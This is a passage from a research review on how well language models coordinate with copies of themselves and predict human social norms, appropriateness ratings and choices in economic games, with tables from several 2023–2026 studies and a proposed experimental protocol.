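Copies that were just picking agreed almost twice as often as people who were paid to match, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of coordination. The rise between the first two columns is more informative. It is similar for all three kinds of pair, at 17 points for people, 16 for different models and 14 for copies. The figure for copies is probably too low, because only the prompts with a reward told models to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the picking prompt, agreement between copies fell from 57 to 45 percent in the 14 models that were still available.

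Some of the rise looks like the reasoning about focal points that Schelling described. The models answered 1 in 5.8 percent of cases when asked for any positive number and in 78.8 percent when they had to match, a change that repeating a favourite answer would not produce. But the models differed widely. Twelve of the 16 agreed with their copies more often when matching was rewarded than when they simply picked an answer, and three agreed less often. Google's Gemma3-27B agreed with itself 92 or 93 percent of the time under all three instructions, even when agreement lost it the reward.

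Telling the models who their partner was had little effect on how often they agreed. Describing the partner as an identical copy instead of "another LLM" raised agreement by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and lowered it by 2 points when differing was rewarded. Describing the partner as a person had even smaller effects. This would be worrying in a study of norms, where the right answer depends on whose judgments a player has to match. But cities and colours are not an ideal test, because the most obvious choice may be the same for people and models.

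Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that the other players were running the same model. They scored each result from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for an equilibrium among players who cannot communicate. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in nearly every two-player game. Several open-weight models scored above 0 when both players gained by choosing the same action, but below −0.5 when they gained by choosing different ones. Being alike helps copies in the first kind of game but hurts them in the second. Researchers can therefore test whether agreement between copies is a habit by checking whether it persists when the prompt rewards disagreement.

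### What models coordinate on

Open questions allow almost any answer, whereas the Krupka–Weber task offers four fixed ratings. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel to that task because it used short lists of options. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models 28 questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier study. Subjects had to pick an option, guess what a partner had picked, or coordinate with a partner. Aharon and colleagues multiplied the probability that two answers match by the number of options, so choosing at random scores about 1 and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

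| Task | People | Large Llama models | Large Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Telling people to coordinate, rather than just pick an option, raised their scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. Telling the models to coordinate raised their scores by only 0.15 to 0.29. The models mostly agreed because they already had the same preferences among the options.

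These preferences were sometimes very unlike people's. When people had to coordinate on champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, nearly all chose money, and they scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.8 they scored when only picking. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, while many models chose 1979, the only prime number. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often wrote a long analysis and then chose whichever option came first in a shuffled list.

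Models that agree with each other can therefore coordinate poorly with people. When Aharon and colleagues mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers with human ones in the coordination task, the score was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham than for people alone. These gaps shrank to 0.09 and 0.49 when the prompt said that the model and its partner were in the city and told the model to choose as a local person would. The model evidently had some of the relevant knowledge but did not use it until the prompt named the group. Researchers who want a model to estimate a human norm should therefore name the group of people in the prompt.

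The order of a list can also produce agreement that looks like a convention. In one of Bin Tareaf's experiments, 24 agents running the same model met in random pairs and tried to propose the same name from a list of ten. With five of the models, the first twenty pairs all matched on the first name in the list. Every agent saw the names in the same order, and the program replaced unreadable answers with the first name. When each agent received its own shuffled list, the groups took between 75 and 129 meetings to establish a convention, up from 50, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. All the agents in a group still ended up with the same name, so they also shared a preference among the names themselves.

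When copies of a model all choose "very socially inappropriate" from the four appropriateness ratings, their agreement may reflect a norm, or a shared tendency to choose extreme ratings or the first one listed. In experiments on people, irrelevant cues had little effect where the norm was clear, but they can have large effects on models. Swapping the order of the two actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma reduced Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points.

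### Repeated draws from one model

Asking one model the same question 100 times produces 100 answers from a single subject. Human raters learned their norms in different families, schools and workplaces and could have disagreed, so their agreement is evidence of a shared norm. A model's answers to an identical prompt, by contrast, differ because the program chooses at random among likely next words.

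Those differences are often tiny. In Wang and colleagues' dictator game, GPT-4o gave away exactly $50 of $100 every time. Across several games, they found that the typical spread of answers, as a share of the possible range, was 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 0.231 for people. The small Llama model reached 0.218, but its spread was noise rather than the range of opinion found among people. Experimenters can also adjust how much copies disagree by changing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies agreed less at the highest temperature and more at the lowest.

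Adding models helps more than adding draws. A standard formula for clustered samples shows how much:

effective number of subjects = total draws ÷ (1 + (draws per model − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the share of the variation in answers that lies between models rather than within them. With ten models, 100 draws from each and a hypothetical *ρ* of 0.8, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 12 independent subjects would. Even 12 is too high, because the formula treats the models as independent, although developers train them on much of the same text.

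A study's result can also depend on which models it includes. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. Coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, but cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across successive generations of small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's, so a norm profile from one model may not even describe its successor.

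Researchers sometimes create variety by giving each copy of a model a persona, with traits such as age, occupation and education level. Ballestero and colleagues took 50 personas from their human participants. The personas brought the models' answers closer to people's, but when the game rewarded different answers, copies still gave the same answer more often than people did.

### Translating a human experiment

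Each of these problems arises from a decision that experimenters who study people never have to make. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make such decisions explicit. It compares running a human norm experiment on AI agents to translating a text, and divides the work into four layers. The paper matches the living person to the underlying model, and the person's private information to the data the agent receives and acts on. It also matches interaction between people to the rules by which a program passes messages between agents, and the experimenter's intervention to the workflow in which the agents operate.

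At each layer, the researcher can translate the original design literally or spell out something it left implicit. For example, people in a discussion take turns without instructions, but agents may need a fixed speaking order. The researcher records the reason for each choice and tests how much the result depends on it. These steps are also meant to prevent "translation hacking", or adjusting the design until the agents produce the desired result.

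A prompt can reproduce much of the Krupka–Weber task word for word, including the situation, the list of actions and the four ratings. But it has to describe the other raters, whom a student in a Pittsburgh laboratory can see. The researcher must also decide whether to show the model all eleven actions together, as Krupka and Weber did with their raters, or one at a time. Showing them one at a time may have narrowed the range of ratings in König-Kersting's study.

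Deck and colleagues tried the method on an experiment in which groups agree on a principle for distributing income before they know their own place in the distribution. Like human groups, groups of agents favoured maximising overall income while guaranteeing a minimum. They were much more uniform in this choice than human groups, and the results changed with the model and with the language of the persona descriptions. Groups built from a single model might well be this uniform even if deliberation had no effect on them.

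### A protocol with four questions

The following design would separate a model's own rating from what it predicts that others will answer.

1. Choose the situations. Some should be familiar, such as the dictator game, and some should be new, because a model may have read the published ratings for the familiar ones. Pay a fresh group of people to rate the new situations in the ordinary Krupka–Weber task, and don't publish their answers until the models have finished.
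2. For each action, ask the model four questions, each in a separate session so that no answer influences another. How appropriate is the action in its own judgment? Which rating did most people in a named group give? Which rating will most of a named set of other models give? Which rating will most copies of itself give?
3. Promise a reward for a correct answer to the last three questions in half of the sessions, and leave it out of the rest.
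4. Vary the order of the ratings, replace their names with arbitrary codes in some sessions, and use several wordings of every question.
5. Compare the predictions about people with the human answers. Compare the predictions about other models and about copies with what those models and copies answered to the same question.
6. Run two controls. In one, copies try to match on the same four ratings without any situation to judge. In the other, the reward goes to copies that differ.

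Researchers have already asked models a version of the question about people for 555 everyday scenarios, in a study that the next section covers. The other questions are needed to find out whether a correct answer depends on whom the model has to match.

Suppose two agents share a budget of computing time. One finishes early with four hours left over and keeps them, although the other is waiting. Suppose also that most people rate this as somewhat inappropriate and most of the other models rate it as very inappropriate. The table gives four invented patterns of answers, with the model's most common answer to each question and the share of 100 draws in which that answer appeared.

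| Pattern | Own rating | Most people | Most other models | Most copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer throughout | Very inappropriate (96%) | Very inappropriate (95%) | Very inappropriate (97%) | Very inappropriate (96%) |
| People and models separated | Very inappropriate (90%) | Somewhat inappropriate (84%) | Very inappropriate (80%) | Very inappropriate (91%) |
| Copies meet on a label | Somewhat inappropriate (88%) | Somewhat inappropriate (86%) | Somewhat inappropriate (75%) | Very appropriate (92%) |
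| Own rating set aside | Somewhat appropriate (81%) | Somewhat inappropriate (86%) | Very inappropriate (78%) | Somewhat inappropriate (80%) |

A model that gives the same answer throughout agrees with its copy at least 92 percent of the time and would win nearly every bonus for matching copies. If we asked only about copies, we would conclude that they share a strong norm. Yet the model is wrong about people, and we cannot tell its predictions apart from its own rating repeated three times. If people had also rated the action as very inappropriate, the model would have been right about everyone, but we still could not tell whether it was predicting others' ratings or repeating its own. The protocol therefore needs situations in which the groups disagree.

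If a model predicts different ratings for people and for models, and is right about both, that is the best evidence of the four results that it can represent the standards of different groups. The foreign-born students who rated tipping and punctuality did something similar. If the game is familiar, the human ratings may have been in the model's training data. Using a new situation rules out that explanation, but the model could still be applying a general rule, such as that AI systems are stricter than people.

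When copies of a model coordinate on "very appropriate", a rating that the model neither gives as its own view nor attributes to anyone else, they do so without using a norm. The variations show how they coordinate. If the answer changes when a different rating is listed first, the copies are following the order of the list. If they still choose "very appropriate" when there is no situation to judge, the label is their focal point.

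The last pattern resembles the pluralistic ignorance among the Saudi husbands. The copies mostly rate keeping the hours as somewhat appropriate, but each predicts that the others will call it somewhat inappropriate, and most of them earn the bonus. A two-step version would reveal the mistake by asking what most copies gave as their *own* rating. The pattern may also arise because the phrase "own judgment" triggers a different style of answer from the word "copies", which can only be ruled out by rewording the questions.

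The reward may have no effect, but that would not invalidate the results, because the last three questions already specify what counts as a correct answer. Draws are easy to collect, so the limit is how many models and wordings the researcher is willing to prepare. With 1,000 draws per question, taking five from each of ten models in each of twenty wordings would be far more informative than taking all of them from one model with one prompt.

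## How closely models' appropriateness ratings match human ratings

The best-known result on models and everyday norms comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), in which four language models predicted how Americans would rate 555 everyday scenarios. The predictions were closer to the average American rating than nearly every individual American's ratings were. The result is less impressive than it sounds, partly because of how the comparison works, and the match is weaker in other countries and on less familiar questions.

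### Predicting 555 ratings

Strimling and colleagues created scenarios by combining 37 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing and working on a laptop, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. They recruited 555 Americans online for a balance of gender, age, education and political views. In January 2023, each participant rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

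The researchers asked each model to imagine that "a number of people from the United States" had rated a scenario on this scale, and to "estimate the average rating that these U.S. respondents would give", to two decimal places and without comment. They also explained how to read the scenarios, so that "writing on a bus" would mean writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. Each model answered five times per scenario, and the researchers averaged the five answers.

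| Model | R² | Mean absolute error | People outperformed | People outperformed, predictions rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82–0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

R² is the share of the variation in human averages across scenarios that a model's predictions account for. It ignores constant bias, so a model that guessed exactly 2 points too low every time would still score 1. Mean absolute error, the average distance between the predictions and the human averages, does include such a bias. If a model predicts 6, 3 and 8 where the human averages are 7, 3 and 6, it misses by 1, 0 and 2, and its mean absolute error is 1. GPT-5 had the highest R² but a larger error than GPT-4.5, which means its predictions tracked the differences between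 scenarios more closely but were further from the human averages.

### Why a guess at the average beats most people

Suppose ten people rate how appropriate it is to sing in a park, and five say 9 while the other five say 5. The average is 7, so each person's rating is 2 points away from it. A model that predicts 6 is only 1 point away and outperforms everyone in the group. The people made no mistake, because they were giving their own ratings rather than predicting the average.

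The same thing happens in the real data. Each human average comes from about 40 ratings, and the median standard error is 0.32, so individual ratings of a scenario typically have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If they follow a bell curve, an ordinary participant misses the average by about 1.6 points, roughly twice as much as the models do. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, so the last column of the table is the fairer comparison. The models could still improve, since a predictor that gave the exact average rating for the whole American population would have an error of only about 0.26 against a sample of this size.

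Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the models and the people had different tasks, but defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are reporting what they believe the shared standard is, more than their personal taste. This is plausible for uncontroversial behaviour, and in the dictator game people's own ratings were close to their guesses about others. The argument fails wherever there is pluralistic ignorance. Even if every participant was trying to report the shared standard, each had only one person's experience to go on, while the prompt told the models to estimate an average.

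A follow-up by the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removes the mismatch by comparing six models with 320 people who also estimated the norms for the 555 scenarios. The models clearly outperformed the average person, so the unequal tasks do not fully explain the original result. Hybrids of human and model estimates did even better.

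### The largest errors

Strimling and colleagues list the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5's ratings were furthest from the human average, and give the other models' errors on the same scenarios. Seven of the ten are below. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour as less appropriate than people did.

| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
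| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Running at a football game | 4.55 | +3.22 | +1.14 | +3.30 | +1.97 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
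| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |

The human raters probably assumed that someone reading in church was reading hymns or prayers, as people there usually are. Three of the models rated it lower, as if the person were reading a novel during the sermon. Mumbling at the movies is considerate because it disturbs others less than talking normally, though the word sounds rude. Only GPT-4.5 underrated waving to a friend in one's own room, so that error seems specific to that model.

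Across all ten scenarios, the other three models erred in the same direction as GPT-4.5 in 24 of 30 cases. Over the full set of 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Some correlation is unavoidable because every model's errors include the sampling noise in the same human ratings, but that noise would produce a correlation of only about 0.1. The rest suggests that the models learned similar mistakes from similar text. Averaging several models' ratings therefore won't remove these errors, and agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right about people.

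### Newer models and other countries

All four models are now out of date. Nobody seems to have rerun the 555 scenarios with the leading models of late 2026, but the same group has tested three models from earlier in the year on similar material. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared ratings from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with those from a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 150 scenarios, made by combining 15 behaviours with 10 situations. The prompt was almost the same as before, except that it named the society and used a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

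Within a society, the average error ranged from 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4. That is 14 to 19 percent of the scale's range of 5 points, compared with 8 to 10 percent in the American study. The scenarios and samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5 on the same material. All four models predicted stricter ratings than people gave, by 0.19 to 0.64 points.

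The models did much worse at predicting how societies differ. For a typical scenario, the predictions' spread across the 90 societies was less than half the survey's. The predictions also only weakly matched which societies were stricter. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues correlated the predictions with the survey averages across societies, and the mean correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33. Noise in the survey would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.90. A model can therefore rate arguing at a party as less appropriate than talking in a public park almost everywhere, and still be unable to predict whether Brazilians or Germans object more to the argument.

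GPT-5's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did best on behaviour that respondents called vulgar, possibly because people write more about cultural differences in kissing than in newspaper reading.

Prompting models in the language of the survey helped a little. In the 16 societies where Eriksson and colleagues tried it, the mean correlation rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the predicted differences between societies grew but remained too small. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between the two countries in either language.

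The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and about 70 percent of respondents were students. But students' average ratings were nearly identical to those of the full sample, and telling GPT-5 to predict university students' ratings barely improved its match with the human ratings.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked for the model's own judgment instead of a prediction. They gave GPT-4o-mini 13 questions from two large international surveys about whether actions such as cheating on taxes, divorce and political violence can be justified. The questions were in the languages in which each country had held its survey, and nothing told the model which country's views to represent. The researchers then measured the moral distance between each pair of countries, once from the surveys and once from the model's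 answers:

distance = square root of the average, over all questions, of (difference between the two countries' scores)²

Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries were closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in people's answers, while distances within each group were about the same or slightly larger. The pattern depended on the topic. The model almost always rated fare-dodging, tax cheating and bribery as wrong, and much more firmly than people do. On abortion, divorce and homosexuality, its answers clustered around those typical of Western countries, whatever the language. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did. Countries surveyed only in Arabic, such as Egypt and Jordan, necessarily receive the same answers from the model, so the method itself accounts for some of the reduced difference between countries.

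Models also make errors other than losing variety. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

### Small changes of wording

A model could match human ratings of a scenario because its training text contained the scenario, the ratings or something very similar. Such a model may fail on a scenario with similar wording but a different meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with 30 moral scenarios from a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated at 0.95 with people's. They changed the meaning of each scenario by altering a word or two, sometimes only a single letter. After exclusions, 374 Americans rated either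 the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

| Original | Reworded | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him | … to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigns to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | … rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finds a briefcase and looks for its owner | … for its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
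| Sets traps to kill stray cats | … to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Rescues an injured kitten from a tree | Rescues a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

The ratings of all four models that Schröder and colleagues tested correlated with people's ratings at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. People changed their ratings by an average of 2.20 points after the rewording, compared with 1.18 for Llama 3.1 and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained on about 10 million human answers from 160 psychology experiments, matched people no better than Llama did.

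Memorisation would explain both results. If a model rates a sentence by how closely it resembles sentences it has seen, it will give the published human verdict for both the original scenario and a copy with one word changed. This could happen even if the model has stored no ratings, provided that the text it has seen about cutting off an elder's beard is nearly always disapproving.

The 555 everyday scenarios could have the same problem, since their design extends one that psychologists published in 1974. But verbatim recall is unlikely to explain the whole match, because a model that had memorised the answers would not have rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02 when people rated it at 7.72.

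Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, reply that the reworded scenarios were a poor test. Dillion also led the 2023 study that Schröder and colleagues criticised, so this is a defence as well as a replication. Her team had people rate how confusing the scenarios were. Schröder and colleagues' reworded versions, which included rescuing a tree from a kitten, scored 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals. People also disagreed more about how moral the reworded versions were.

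Dillion and colleagues then wrote 72 rewordings of their own, which changed how much harm or help an action caused, how vulnerable the other person was, or whether the action was intentional. A sample of 727 Americans rated these and the 72 originals. Ratings from the four models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, correlated with people's ratings at 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new versions. The models' average error was 0.08 points higher on the new versions, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test was harder the more the rewordings changed people's own ratings, but the size of that change can't be determined from the correlations alone.

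Confusion explains some of the original failure but probably not all of it. On Schröder and colleagues' scenarios, rewording increased the models' error by 1.08 points. After adjusting for how confusing people found each scenario, the increase was 0.63 points and still statistically significant. It fell to 0.44 points and lost significance only after a further adjustment for how much people disagreed. With 30 pairs of scenarios, an effect of that size could easily be real even though it isn't statistically significant. A campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners is also not confusing, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it almost as highly as a campaign to free innocent ones. Small models from 2024 seem to have often overlooked a decisive word, and newer models seem to do so much less when the scenario makes sense.

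### Asking for the whole range of answers

Dillion and colleagues also address the complaint that models give nearly the same answer every time, while people disagree. Researchers usually estimate a model's range of answers by asking it the same question hundreds of times. Dillion and colleagues asked about each scenario 500 times and compared the results with those from more direct requests. In one, they asked the model what proportion of people would choose each rating from −4 to 4. In another, they asked it to estimate the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings, then used these to draw a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale.

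One measure of each method's accuracy was total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. If people split evenly between −2 and 2 and a model always answers 0, the distance is 1, the worst possible, even though the model's average is exactly right. The distance would be 0 if the model predicted the even split.

Repeated questioning was among the worst methods for every model. The best methods for GPT-5 were stated proportions and a blend of those proportions with the bell curve. The blend also had the lowest total variation distance for GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-3.5 did better with just a mean and standard deviation. Qwen3-32B gave usable proportions for only 81 of 144 scenarios.

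The direct methods also worked best on a survey of family values in 32 countries. The survey came out after the two models tested on it had finished training, so memorised answers probably don't explain the advantage. Having a model play individual respondents worked less well. When Llama 3.3 received the age, sex, religion and other details of 16,000 participants, its answers correlated with theirs at only 0.28.

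Models evidently contain more information about human disagreement than their repeated answers suggest, though they are less reliable about their own mistakes. GPT-5's estimates of how confusing people would find a scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's actual confusion, but its confidence in a rating was unrelated to how wrong that rating was. GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident when its rating was further off.

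### What people call reasonable

The law often judges conduct by whether it is reasonable. Judgments of reasonableness seem to mix what people do with what they ought to do, which Bicchieri's definition keeps separate. An earlier survey of more than 200 people by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia found that the amount of something people call reasonable usually lies between the amount they think is average and the amount they think is ideal.

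Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models Tobia's 13 questions and 12 new ones, 20 times each. They also surveyed 500 people. About half gave reasonable amounts, and the rest gave ideal amounts. The models' answers were statistically indistinguishable from people's on some questions, such as how many weeks late a building project can be, but very different on others.

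| What is reasonable? | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |

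Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgments fairly well and that no median is wildly different. That understates the gap between the models' median of 90 days and the human median of 10. Wherever the table shows a difference, the models allowed governments and companies more than people did. One possible reason is that models reproduce limits from laws and contracts in their training data, whereas people answer from a sense of what would be fair.

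The models also agreed with one another far more than people agreed with one another. Nearly all of them said that reasonable notice from a landlord means 24 hours, which treats a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Their answers were only very slightly closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated. For example, their similarity score was 0.706 with graduates and 0.687 with people without a bachelor's degree, where 1 is a perfect match.

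### Judging people who refuse to help

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, by Alexandre Pires and colleagues, shows that models that agree on easy cases can disagree on harder ones, though it has no human ratings for comparison. In each of 43,200 prompts, one person helps or refuses to help another, and the model must call the first person good or bad. The prompt also states whether the model previously judged the person in need to be good or bad.

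When the person in need was good, 20 of the 21 models judged helping good and refusing bad, as expected. The models disagreed when that person was bad. Theorists of cooperation distinguish four simple norms for this case, and Pires and colleagues simulated a separate population following each one. The last column shows roughly the share of encounters in which people helped when everyone agreed on who was good and who was bad.

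| Norm | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one near stern judging. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so their positions matter less than how much they differed. How the norms rank on cooperation also depends on the simulation. When people hold private opinions of one another, stern judging produces almost no cooperation, while image scoring still produces a moderate amount.

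The verdicts also changed with the prompt. When Pires and colleagues told four of the models that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring, a norm under which every refusal to cooperate is bad. In the simulation with shared opinions, image scoring produces much less cooperation than stern judging.

A correlation over hundreds of varied scenarios reveals little about cases like these, because most of the variation comes from contrasts that nearly everyone would get right, such as fighting in church versus drinking water in a park. A model can do very well on those and still be unpredictable where a norm has exceptions.

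### What a high correlation could mean

Suppose a model rates reading in church at 6.4, almost exactly the American average. The number could reflect three different things.

The model may have knowledge of a human norm. This is what Strimling and colleagues asked for, and their results are strong evidence of it for everyday behaviour in the United States. Like the foreign-born students who rated tipping and punctuality, a model can have such knowledge about a group it doesn't belong to. (Knowing what people approve of is also different from knowing what they do, which the next section takes up.)

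The model may instead have a personal normative belief, a view of its own that happens to match the human ratings. Schröder, Vicario and Patel and their colleagues came closer to asking for this, because they asked for a judgment rather than a prediction. The match could come from the training text or from developers' efforts to make the model behave well. If the view is the model's own, its rating should stay the same when it is told that Americans have changed their minds about reading in church, whereas a prediction about Americans should change.

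These two are hard to tell apart with American data, because when Eriksson and colleagues left the society out of the prompt, each model's ratings differed from its predictions for the United States by an average of only 0.11 to 0.20 points on the 5-point scale. Topics on which models are stricter than people are more useful. GPT-4o-mini's near-total condemnation of fare-dodging doesn't match what people in most countries think, so it looks more like a view the model acquired in training. Asking the same model for both its own rating and its prediction, as in the four-question protocol of the previous section, would test this directly.

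The rating could also reflect a normative expectation, but that has to concern one's own reference group. For an American sitting in church, a good estimate of the average American rating comes close to a normative expectation, because the people in the next pew are also American. A language-model agent's estimate is much further from one, because the prompt asked about survey respondents who will never see what the agent does, and the rating concerned someone else's behaviour. To count as a normative expectation, the estimate would have to be about what users, developers or other agents think this agent should do in its situation.

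Such an expectation often includes a belief about what happens to people who break the rule. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which Bicchieri co-wrote, points out that alignment work has mostly taught models what is acceptable, although social competence also requires anticipating who will enforce a rule and how. A rating of 6.4 for reading in church doesn't show who would object, or whether they would frown, complain or say nothing.

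## What models expect people to do

In Krupka and Weber's dictator game, most raters strongly approved of an equal split, but few dictators made one. A model's estimate of the share of people who split equally should therefore be much lower than its estimate of the share who approve of doing so. A model that does not distinguish behavior from approval might answer 80 percent to both questions. Its appropriateness ratings would look excellent, and the mistake would appear only in its answer about behavior.

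In a related mistake, GPT-4 overestimated how much people give away in dictator games. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2023) gave the model the instructions of 108 dictator-game experiments from 12 countries and asked how 1,000 people living in the country where each experiment was run would choose. In the 94 standard games, participants had given away an average of 30.6 percent of the money, and GPT-4 predicted 42.4 percent.

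| Share given away | Actual dictators | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 predicted too few equal splits and far too many people giving everything away. It overestimated people's generosity, but it did not simply predict what people approve of. That would have led it to predict too many equal splits, and Krupka and Weber's raters disagreed about giving everything away. In games where dictators could also take money, GPT-4 predicted that they would give some away on average, but they took some.

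### Predicting cooperation in 2023

Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for both choices and predictions in a prisoner's dilemma where the second player sees the first player's move. Each player earns 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player earns 5. Each model answered all the questions 200 times, and the researchers compared the answers with those from an earlier human experiment.

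| How often the second player cooperates | After the first player cooperates | After the first player defects |
|---|---|---|
| People's actual choices | 47% | 16% |
| People's predictions | 48.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4's predictions about people | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4's own choices | 93% | 68.5% |
| GPT-3.5's predictions about people | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| GPT-3.5's own choices | 65% | 69.5% |

GPT-4's larger error was in predicting what people do when they have just been betrayed. Real players were three times as likely to cooperate with a cooperator as with a defector, but GPT-4 predicted almost no difference. It therefore missed that human cooperation is conditional, which is the feature that matters most for Bicchieri's definition.

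These predictions do not explain why GPT-4 cooperated as first player 88 percent of the time. If people behaved as it predicted, defecting first would earn about 33.5 on average and cooperating only 21.3. Bauer and colleagues asked for all the choices and predictions in a single prompt, so a model's predictions may partly reflect the choices it had just made.

Both models are now obsolete, and nobody seems to have published the same test with the leading models of late 2026. *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) found the same optimism in GPT-4o. The best recent evidence is *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on predicting people's personality-survey answers and their choices in economic games. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did best overall. General-purpose models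 predicted the average fairly well but underestimated how much people differ. The benchmark's error measures don't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so they can't show whether these models still expect too much generosity.

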